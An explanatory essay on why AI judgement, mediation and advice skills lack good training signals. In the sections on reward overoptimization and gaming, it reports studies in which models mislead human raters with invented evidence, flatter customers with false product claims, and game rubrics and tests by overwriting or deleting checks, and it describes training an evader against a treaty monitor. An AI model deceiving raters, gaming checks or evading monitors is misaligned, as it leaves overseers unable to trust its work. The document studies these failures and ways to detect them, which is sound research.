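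The signal is fairly cheap. Paying five people £12 an hour to spend 15 minutes each on a draft costs £15, and a reward model can then score many more drafts without them. But a draft can win approval by being vague. If a group is discussing whether to charge drivers who enter the city centre, all five members might endorse a statement that the city should cut traffic while protecting local shops, while only three might endorse a charge of £8 on weekday mornings. Training on endorsement favours the first draft, even though it doesn't settle whether to charge drivers.

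Endorsement also leaves out people outside the group, such as the commuters who would pay, and it doesn't show whether members will keep the agreement. Members can exaggerate their objections to move the draft toward their position. If most mediators ran on the same company's model, a bias in that model would tilt many agreements in the same direction.

A developer could partly correct for these faults by rewarding specific commitments or by asking the group again after six months. The six-month check would be much better evidence, but it would lower mediation's delay score to 0. A developer can therefore learn quickly whether people like an agreement, but has to wait to learn whether it works.

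### Planted violations

Monitoring whether parties keep an agreement is the clearest exception to the idea that coordination skills lack good training signals, because a tester who hides a violation already knows the right answer. Suppose several companies agree not to train any model above a certain size, and a monitoring system reads the power and activity records of their data centres. The tester can generate thousands of honest records, alter some to conceal a forbidden training run, and reward the system for flagging the altered ones. Each check takes seconds, and the tester can repeat it at will. Airports test their screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage.

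Planted violations also let testers measure error rates precisely, which monitoring needs because real violations are rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 hides a violation. A system that catches 95% of violations but also flags 1% of clean records will, among 100,000 records, flag 95 of the 100 with violations and 999 without, so more than nine alarms in ten will be false. If training cuts the false alarms to one clean record in 10,000, about 90% of alarms will be real. Confirming such a low rate takes tens of thousands of test records, which a computer can easily handle but a panel of experts cannot.

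However, planted violations cover only the methods the tester has thought of, and a government that wants to cheat will look for others. Developers can respond by training a second model to hide violations, rewarding it whenever the monitor misses one. This should make the monitor more robust, but it also produces a model that is good at evasion. Similarly, training models to find and repair software flaws improves both attack and defense.

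Some monitoring work remains hard to check. Physical inspections cost far more than reading records, and violations that a monitor misses in the real world may never be discovered. The parties may also disagree about whether a breach occurred or was deliberate. A monitor can work only if the parties let it see their records. They might be more willing if an AI auditor answered a few agreed questions and then deleted the data, though they would have to trust the machine it runs on. The technical skill of spotting violations should still advance about as quickly as other skills that programs can check.

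### Advice on decisions that happen once

Suppose an adviser tells a minister to hold out for a better trade deal instead of accepting the current offer, and six months later a new government on the other side offers less. The advice may still have been right if waiting had a 70% chance of paying off. It may also have made no difference, because the old offer might have collapsed anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the minister had signed.

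Luck would average out over many similar decisions. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations turn out well 60% of the time and a mediocre one's 50%. Telling them apart at the usual 95% level would take about 188 decisions from each. At four decisions a year, that would take 47 years, and both the world and the advisers would change in that time. People would also have to agree on which decisions turned out well, but a minister's opponents will probably call a result a failure even if the minister calls it a success.

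Expert opinion is available sooner than outcomes are. However, an expert who reads the advice before the outcome is known can judge only whether the argument is convincing, and a model trained on such judgements learns to write convincing arguments. An expert who reads it afterwards will find it hard to ignore how things went. Experts in strategy also often disagree, because they learned from a small number of decisions and never saw how the alternatives would have turned out. A written rubric can increase their agreement without making their judgements more accurate.

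Part of an adviser's job is forecasting, which has a training signal. The forecasts an adviser needs are conditional, such as the chance of a tariff war if the minister signs and the chance if the minister doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a tester needs about 3,840 questions to get 384 answers. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the models still trailed the best superforecasters.

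Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an adviser. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists, even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, crises might follow trade deals because governments sign them when they are already in trouble. To give good advice, an adviser needs to know what the decision itself would cause.

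A forecaster can try to separate the two by accounting for other factors, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but only somewhat expensive for an AI. Alexander says that at least one company does something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works. Any factor the forecaster leaves out can still make the answer wrong.

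Games avoid the problem because players can replay them. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test causal forecasts. Its researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision, play on many times, and compare the results, which isn't possible with real decisions. A developer could use the same setup to train a model as well as test it.

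But the game's rules define winning, and its rulers face no voters, no allies who remember past conduct and no uncertainty about how the world works. For now, the institute only wants to learn how well AI models distinguish ordinary, conditional and causal questions, an ability that may carry over to the real world even if knowledge of the game doesn't. Testing whether practice on replayed games improves advice about real decisions would still require waiting for real outcomes.

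## What goes wrong when judgement is trained on a stand-in measure

A developer who wants to train a model to advise ministers can't wait years to learn which advice was good, so the reward has to come from a substitute measure. Developers commonly use a model that predicts people's ratings, a written rubric that another model applies, or a comparison with an expert's answer. All three give scores quickly and cheaply, but the scores can become worse measures of quality once a model is trained to raise them.

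### Three substitutes for a verifier

Suppose the task is to write a memo on whether a minister should accept a trade offer. A reward model would learn from people's choices between pairs of memos. As Liu and colleagues describe, it is often a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of memo people compared, its scores for unfamiliar memos are partly guesses, and training a model on those scores pushes it towards writing memos that the reward model overrates.

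A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. For this memo it might give 2 points for stating the deadline, 3 for estimating the chance that the other side withdraws, 2 for discussing farmers, and 3 for avoiding false claims about the other government. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of points earned. A memo that covers all three topics but makes a false claim gets 0.7. Rubrics fail when the judge credits criteria that the memo doesn't meet, or when the memo meets every criterion but is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

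Judges agree more when they follow a rubric. In *CAPE*, Ball (2025) had five annotators assess 500 model outputs and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 when they judged whether medical advice was good, 0.73 when they judged whether it kept to approved drugs and flagged dangers, and 0.98 when they followed an explicit written policy. However, the questions became easier as they became more precise, and Ball's company promotes this method.

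The third substitute is a memo written by an experienced negotiator, and a judge decides whether the model's memo reaches the same conclusion. This method typically fails by rejecting good answers that differ from the expert's. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as examples of bad answers, and 16.4% of them turned out to be right. They also report that rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, where a correct answer can take many forms. Good trade memos can vary even more, and two experts might recommend opposite decisions, so the model would learn the opinions of whoever wrote the expert memo.

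### How quality falls while the score rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard measurement of over-training against a reward model. Measuring the effect with human raters would have taken a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its comparisons of pairs of answers as the truth. They used those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. At each stage they scored the results with the large model.

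True quality, measured from the starting model, followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the distance from the starting model. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the trained model's answers differ from the original's. The constant α reflects how much real improvement the reward model can guide, and β how badly its scores mislead as the answers become unfamiliar.

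With α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero, which is at ln d = 3, or a d of about 20. Quality returns to its starting level where ln d = α/β = 4, at a d of about 55. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's own score ended up growing roughly in proportion to d, so the table assumes it gains one point per unit of d.

| Distance d | Reward model's score | True quality |
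|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 55 | about 0 |
| 70 | 70 | −4.3 |

A developer who watches only the score sees steady progress all the way down the table. Stopping too early also loses much less of the possible gain than stopping too late. Training to half the best distance loses about 15% of it, while training to twice the best distance loses 38%.

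Some answers get high scores by luck, and choosing them would only slow improvement. The decline comes from answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better among its examples, it may keep rewarding length long after the extra words stop helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the formula may not hold for stronger ones.

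The curve has held up in later tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although GPT-4's choices stood in for true quality. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how the best possible gain depends on the number of comparisons M, and found that it grows roughly as

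√(min(ln M, d²))

Training further helps only until d² reaches about ln M, and collecting more comparisons helps only a little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%, and doubling the thousand-comparison ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

This strengthens the argument about training signals for skills that depend on ratings. A noisy test program still gives new information about every attempt, so more training can make up for its mistakes as long as they are random. A reward model built from a fixed set of ratings provides only a limited amount of information, so a skill trained this way would reach a limit as well as improve more slowly.

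### Approval without correctness

In these experiments the raters' judgement was correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and a model can learn to cause them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers, answering two-option questions about a long passage and writing programs. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on ordinary approval signals, then gave 45 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

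| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate. In the first row, people who read the trained model's argument chose the wrong option more than half the time. When both versions of that model were wrong, people approved 41.0% of the original's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's.

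Nobody had told the models to mislead, but the question-answering models learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false claims. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The method had been nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here.

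The models were small and the judges were hurried, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But the task was also easier than judging strategic advice, because the passage contained the right answer to every question. The same kind of flaw appeared in a real product, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Gaming rubrics and model judges

Replacing people with a language model and a rubric makes judging cheaper but doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a cheap, weak judge, which disagreed with three leading models on 17% of medical criteria before training. The other used a stronger judge, which disagreed on 8%. They then counted how many of the criteria the model had newly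 "learned" to meet were rejected by all three leading models.

With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. The judges made the same mistakes throughout, in nearly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited points the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

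A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's answers better on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Such items are easy to list, but no rubric can list every way an answer could mislead.

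Models learn to exploit some of a judge's biases sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two it never did, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. The model exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to show the rewarded feature, because training on good answers reinforced that feature too.

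The damage could be large. Training on health questions raised a benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the planted bias was a bonus for self-praise. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

### Models game checkable tasks too

A checking program can also reward the wrong thing. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a long review of training runs on small budgets, Verma (2026) rates the gap between the check and the goal in each field. The table shows a selection of these ratings, which are one practitioner's judgement.

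| Field | What the program checks | Gap | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | whether the final answer matches | low | misreading or cutting off the answer |
| Repairing software | whether the tests pass | low | every attempt fails, so there is nothing to learn from |
| Writing code | whether tests pass | low to medium | weak tests |
| Answering questions by searching | overlap with the correct words | medium | credit for the wrong passage |
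| Search habits | use of sources, number of searches | high | gaming, unless credit depends on a correct answer |
| Filling in web forms | the final state, plus points for steps | high | completing fields or reaching the last page without submitting |

The gap between the measure and the real goal grows when the check looks for signs of good work, as a rubric does, instead of testing the result. Strict checks can also be exploited. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which models overwrote the tests, deleted checks or ended a program early to get a pass. It also describes a less obvious failure, in which models meet the checker's conditions without doing the reasoning that the task is meant to train. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, asked to find a general rule that fit some examples, listed the examples' labels instead on up to 74% of hard problems.

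The important difference is how easily people can repair the check. A stricter checker almost eliminated the listing trick, and Gupta and Joshi report a project that repaired 9 of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60. When someone finds a wrong program that passes, they can add a test that the program fails, and people will agree that the test belongs there. A developer who finds a bad memo with a high rubric score has to persuade others that the memo is bad before fixing the rubric.

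Cheating can also spread among models already in use, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to fool the test could pass. The instructions forbade fooling the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

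Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Telling single agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission and learn a method even from a rejected one.

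Cheating didn't spread everywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Honest warnings reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

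Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The pattern still matters for training, because companies train new models on the work of older ones. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on records in which only 1.2% of the work involved cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning.

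### An adviser, a forecaster and a mediator

Client satisfaction is the obvious reward for training an adviser, and experiments have shown its effects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's real benefit was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought lacked the feature they needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

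When a chatbot was trained on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily but the real benefit to them fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. One trained model assured a customer that two of three televisions had the required 8K resolution when none did. The customers in the training were simulated, but training on ratings from human clients creates the same incentive, because they also rate advice by the outcome it promises. A minister's adviser could likewise promise a favourable trade deal, and the minister would take much longer to find out that the promise was false.

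A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Rewarding a forecaster for sounding calibrated would probably produce fluent hedging. A judge who reads the reasoning would favour ranges, arguments on both sides and an admission of uncertainty, and a model can write all of these without knowing anything about the question.

Even real calibration is a poor measure of foresight. Suppose that half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because half the events happen, but has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives each event its true probability averages 0.09, and lower is better. Forecasting is the easiest of these three skills to train properly, because a developer can score the probabilities on settled questions and ignore the prose.

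Besides using vague wording, a mediator trained on signatures could drop the hardest issue from the agenda, leave out the party most likely to refuse, or add exit clauses that let parties sign without really committing to anything. Suppose one mediator gets signatures in 90% of talks and 30% of those agreements last, while another gets them in 60% and 70% last. The first produces lasting agreements in 27% of talks and the second in 42%, but a reward for signatures favours the first. It takes years to see whether an agreement lasts, but a warning sign can appear before the signing if someone asks each party separately what it must do by a particular date. If the answers differ, the text has hidden a disagreement.

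### Remedies, and how to notice them failing

Most ways of catching a failure need some cases with known answers. Forecasting has thousands of settled questions, and mediation has some agreements that people later kept or broke. Strategic advice has very few such cases, so a developer could over-train an AI adviser for a long time without noticing.

The usual defence against an outdated reward model is to collect fresh ratings on the improved model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β × d × ln k to the final quality. In the worked example, four rounds would move the peak from a distance of about 20 to about 80 and raise the best quality from 5 to 20. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the last, and they did not test the prediction. It is consistent with the ceiling that Aouad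 and colleagues later derived, because that ceiling assumes developers choose the comparisons without knowing which answers are good, whereas fresh ratings concentrate on answers that have already improved.

Fresh ratings don't help if the model has learned to fool the raters. A developer can check for this by mixing in answers known to be wrong and tracking what share of them the raters approve. If that share rises from one round to the next, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, it suggests the model is getting better at fooling the raters.

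Liang and colleagues delayed the rating until a language model had simulated what happened after the purchase and the rater had seen the outcome. The chatbot trained on these ratings benefited customers, and it also left real people more satisfied in a study. The simulator's mistakes do limited harm as long as it never sees the conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence them. It must still predict the consequences roughly correctly, which is easy when someone buys a television without 8K resolution. But predicting how a government would respond to a trade offer is much of the skill the developer was trying to train. The method is failing if real clients who gave high ratings come to regret their decisions more often than the simulation predicted.

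Held-out checks are measures that training never rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models as one such check, and its scores showed when the weak judge's scores no longer reflected the quality of the answers. They also found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

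A held-out judge can share the blind spots of the judge used in training. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they counted for about two independent votes. In another study they describe, a model trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the stronger judge held back to check it. Two signs of gaming are answers that keep getting longer and disagreement between two kinds of check, as happened when the panel judged with and without the rubric. Verma recommends recording every attempt along with the score for each part of the reward, because gaming raises the reward and so can't be detected from the reward alone.

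Some remedies are specific to rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the criteria keep changing. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best when a stronger model judged answers to unfamiliar questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Hiding criteria doesn't add missing ones, so developers should still have people compare some answers from before and after training without a rubric. If people prefer the earlier answers, the rubric is missing something.

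In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard only one side, and an opponent might have pointed out the invented evidence. Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions with known answers, so its value for strategic advice is uncertain. Debate's weakness is that it rewards winning, and listeners in the persuasion experiments could barely tell who had made false claims. A developer can test for this by having the same model argue the right side of some settled questions and the wrong side of others. If it wins 70% of debates from the right side and 65% from the wrong one, the judge is mostly rewarding rhetoric.

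Grading each step of a long task gives a model more to learn from than one final mark, but also more ways to game the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on a step grader's scores that lost 43% of its gain when researchers merely rephrased its answers. Another model, trained with a step grader's score as its only reward, fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics. Verma proposes rewarding most intermediate steps only if the task succeeds. A model that is just starting out would then get no reward when every attempt fails, so Verma would always reward correct format and safe behaviour, and would reward partial progress only when a program confirms that something has really changed.

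Step grading can work very well when each step is either right or wrong. Ball cites DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained with a model that checks proofs for faults and a second check for faults that model had made up. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Negotiation has few such steps. Acknowledging the other side's concerns is usually a good step, but a model can do it in every message without moving towards a deal. A sign of this problem is that step scores rise while the share of completed agreements stays flat.

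## Telling checkability apart from commercial demand and plentiful data

Coding is the usual example of AI improving fastest where a program can check its work. But coding is also profitable, programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and the people who build AI models know it better than any other field. Any of these could explain why it is ahead. The explanation affects how skills that lag could be improved. If commercial demand drives progress, a government or a foundation could speed up AI mediation by paying for it. If checkability drives progress, the funder would first have to pay for a good way to tell whether a mediation had worked.

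### Four explanations and what each predicts

The checkability explanation for AI's fast progress in coding is that developers can have a model make millions of attempts at code and score each one. The demand explanation is that companies put their effort where customers pay. The data explanation is that models learn mostly from what people have published, and programmers publish more of their work than most professions do. The familiarity explanation is that AI developers can recognise bad code without hiring an expert, and they notice weaknesses early because they use their own coding tools every day.

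All four predict that coding will lead, but they disagree about other work.

| Explanation | Parts of coding that tests don't cover | Chess and formal proof | Legal, office and customer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | lag behind the tested parts | strong | weak where nobody can mark the result |
| Demand | keep up, because buyers want usable code | weak | strong |
| Public data | keep up, because public projects contain finished code | strong in chess, weak in formal proof | uneven, since court rulings are public and customer records mostly aren't |
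| Familiarity | keep up, because developers notice bad code | weak | weak |

### Code that passes its tests

Comparing tasks within coding holds demand, data and familiarity roughly constant. Tests can show whether a change to a program works, but no automated check can reliably measure how easy other people will find the code to read and maintain.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes an agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none usable without changes.

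| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function was missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. But only four of the reviewed attempts had passed. Even if half of all test-passing code were usable, all four attempts in a sample that size would be unusable about 6% of the time.

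In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

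This fits the checkability explanation better than the alternatives. Customers want code they can use, public projects are full of well-documented code, and AI developers know what good code looks like, yet the models did worst on what the tests didn't check. But METR doesn't think the result shows a limit on the models' ability. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to criticism. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults.

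Programs called linters can find most formatting errors in seconds, yet about three quarters of the agent's attempts contained some. A check improves a skill only if someone includes it in training or has the model run it. The March study also found that GPT-5 wrote much poorer code than Anthropic's models, and that the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Companies can evidently improve quality without a test program, and some had made more progress than others.

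The argument about training signals is about how fast skills improve, and a gap in approval doesn't show which skill is improving faster. Some gap was inevitable because METR assumed maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The March study found that the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 20. Restricting the comparison to models that were the best available when released shrank the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence, and it is compatible with no difference in speed.

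Greenblatt's estimates suggest a much larger gap. He estimated that models' time horizon was 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. In his post for Redwood Research, he also estimated that their time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on the suite. Together these imply a 40- to 60-fold gap between easily checked software work and ordinary work at AI companies, which is the work AI developers know best and have the most reason to automate.

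The easily checked tasks also differ in needing no new ideas and splitting into small repairs. A commenter on the Redwood Research post noted that the search for software vulnerabilities splits up just as well, because different people can look in different places. The commenter also expected a large human team working this way to make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover. Some of the 40- to 60-fold gap may therefore come from how well the work divides, which none of the four explanations covers.

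### Chess and formal proof

Chess is one of the most checkable skills. A program can enforce the rules, and engines such as Stockfish judge positions far better than people do. Public databases hold vast numbers of games, but few customers want a chatbot that plays chess. Language models should therefore play well if progress depends on checkability or data, whereas developers should neglect chess if progress depends on demand.

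General-purpose models were mostly poor chess players until recently. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared them with users of chess.com, whose average rating is 611, and found that only OpenAI's o3 played better than that average. Different studies use different rating scales, so comparisons within a study are more informative. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games without tools. The table shows each company's best model, on a scale that starts at the weakest model tested.

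| Company | Best model at chess | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1009 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 773 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |

The standard formula for chess ratings turns a difference D into an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw half. With a difference of 1,089 points, Claude Opus 4.5 would expect about one point from Gemini 3 Pro in 530 games. Yet Anthropic's models had led the standard test of software repair for most of its history, according to METR. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, at 933, also played worse than o3. Chess was equally checkable for all these companies, so the differences must come from what went into each model.

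Language models play chess much better when they are trained for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a language model trained on chess games reached a rating of about 2630, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had an estimated rating of 1750. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) describes a model of only 4 billion parameters, made by connecting a small general language model to a chess network and teaching the language model to read the network's internal representation of the board. The model then analysed the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combined the analyses into one explanation, and trained on the result. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. On the same scale, GPT-5.6-Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, so the small model's expected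 score against GPT-5.6-Sol is about 97%.

Part of that strength comes from the chess network, which already played at a near-superhuman level on its own. But the 915-point rise came after Bhaskar and colleagues had connected the network, and Stockfish helped filter the training examples. Chess could therefore improve quickly once someone chose to train for it, and a university group could afford to do so. The general models' ratings also show that some chess ability comes from general progress, without an obvious commercial reason.

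Counting the letters in a word is an even simpler example. A one-line program can check the answer, and nobody would pay for the skill. Models were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" until their developers fixed the problem.

Formal proof is a useful test of the data explanation, because far less Lean code exists than Python. In April 2026, the best system on the Lean benchmark ArXivLean solved 17% of the problems (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). That November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. Progress was rapid despite the shortage of human examples, which counts against the data explanation. Checkability can't explain the timing either, since Lean had been able to check proofs for more than a decade. The timing must be due to better general models, more training on proofs, or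 both. Mathematical proofs earn little money directly, so if companies did train heavily on them, commercial demand in the ordinary sense wasn't the reason. Prestige and the hope that mathematical reasoning would carry over to other work are more plausible motives.

### Work that sells but is hard to check

Employers spend heavily on legal, office and customer work, but much of it is easier to check than it looks, which makes it harder to use these fields to separate the effect of demand from that of checkability. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how feasible it is to train AI on a job's tasks, computing occupations average 56.1 out of 100, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and financial work 50.4. Payroll clerks, order clerks, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks all score above 70. Drafting letters scores higher for a legal secretary, whose letters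 follow templates, than for a chief executive.

Programming and payroll have similar scores on the index, so if feasibility of training were all that mattered, AI should be about as good at payroll as at programming. Any large lead for coding would have to come from data, familiarity or companies' choice of what to train on. But the index averages eight ratings, and verification was among the lowest, so similar scores could hide a difference in how easily someone can check the work.

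Benchmark scores don't establish how large the lead is. In Doroshenko's list of April 2026, the best model scored 64.4% on a test of agents doing financial work, 92.7% on a mathematics contest and 42.7% on NL2Repo, a coding test. Finance scored above one checkable skill and below another, mostly because of how hard the test writers made each test. A benchmark also needs a way to mark answers, so it tends to leave out the parts of a job that are hard to check. METR suspects that benchmarks of professional work overstate usefulness, as its coding test did.

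Revenue depends on both demand for AI and how well it works. Low sales of legal AI, for example, could mean either that lawyers don't want it or that it doesn't work. The wages employers already pay for a kind of work are a better measure of demand, because they don't depend on how good AI is. Executives' time is expensive, so demand to automate their work should be strong. Yet in the same index, executive positions have the lowest average of any level of seniority, at 34.2, compared with 42.9 for mid-level positions. If AI automated executives' decisions before mid-level work, that would be good evidence for the demand explanation.

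The clearest case of strong demand without a good check is again in software. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) said AI-written code often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program, they couldn't. He suspects training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Every customer for coding tools would benefit from simpler code, so demand alone evidently hadn't fixed the problem. But he sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks AI companies just haven't done it yet.

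### What laboratories choose to train on

In his original essay, from November 2025, Karpathy called verifiability the best predictor of what AI would automate. By April 2026 he thought this was incomplete. In the Sequoia interview he described AI's uneven abilities as some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care". He said companies build more practice environments for skills that are worth more money, and that many checkable tasks are probably missing from training because they have little economic value. In a post about the interview, Karpathy (2026) wrote that expected revenue determines what companies put into reinforcement learning, but that he still wasn't fully satisfied with the account.

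Karpathy's example was chess. Many people noticed that GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and some took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to pretraining. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach calls this jump the proof point, but it is an anecdote, and one version of GPT-3.5 already had an estimated rating of 1750, which makes a dramatic improvement less likely. The example also concerns data rather than reinforcement learning. The gap between companies in *Game Arena* is better evidence for the same idea.

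Karpathy's page also has a summary written by an AI model, which turns the idea into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

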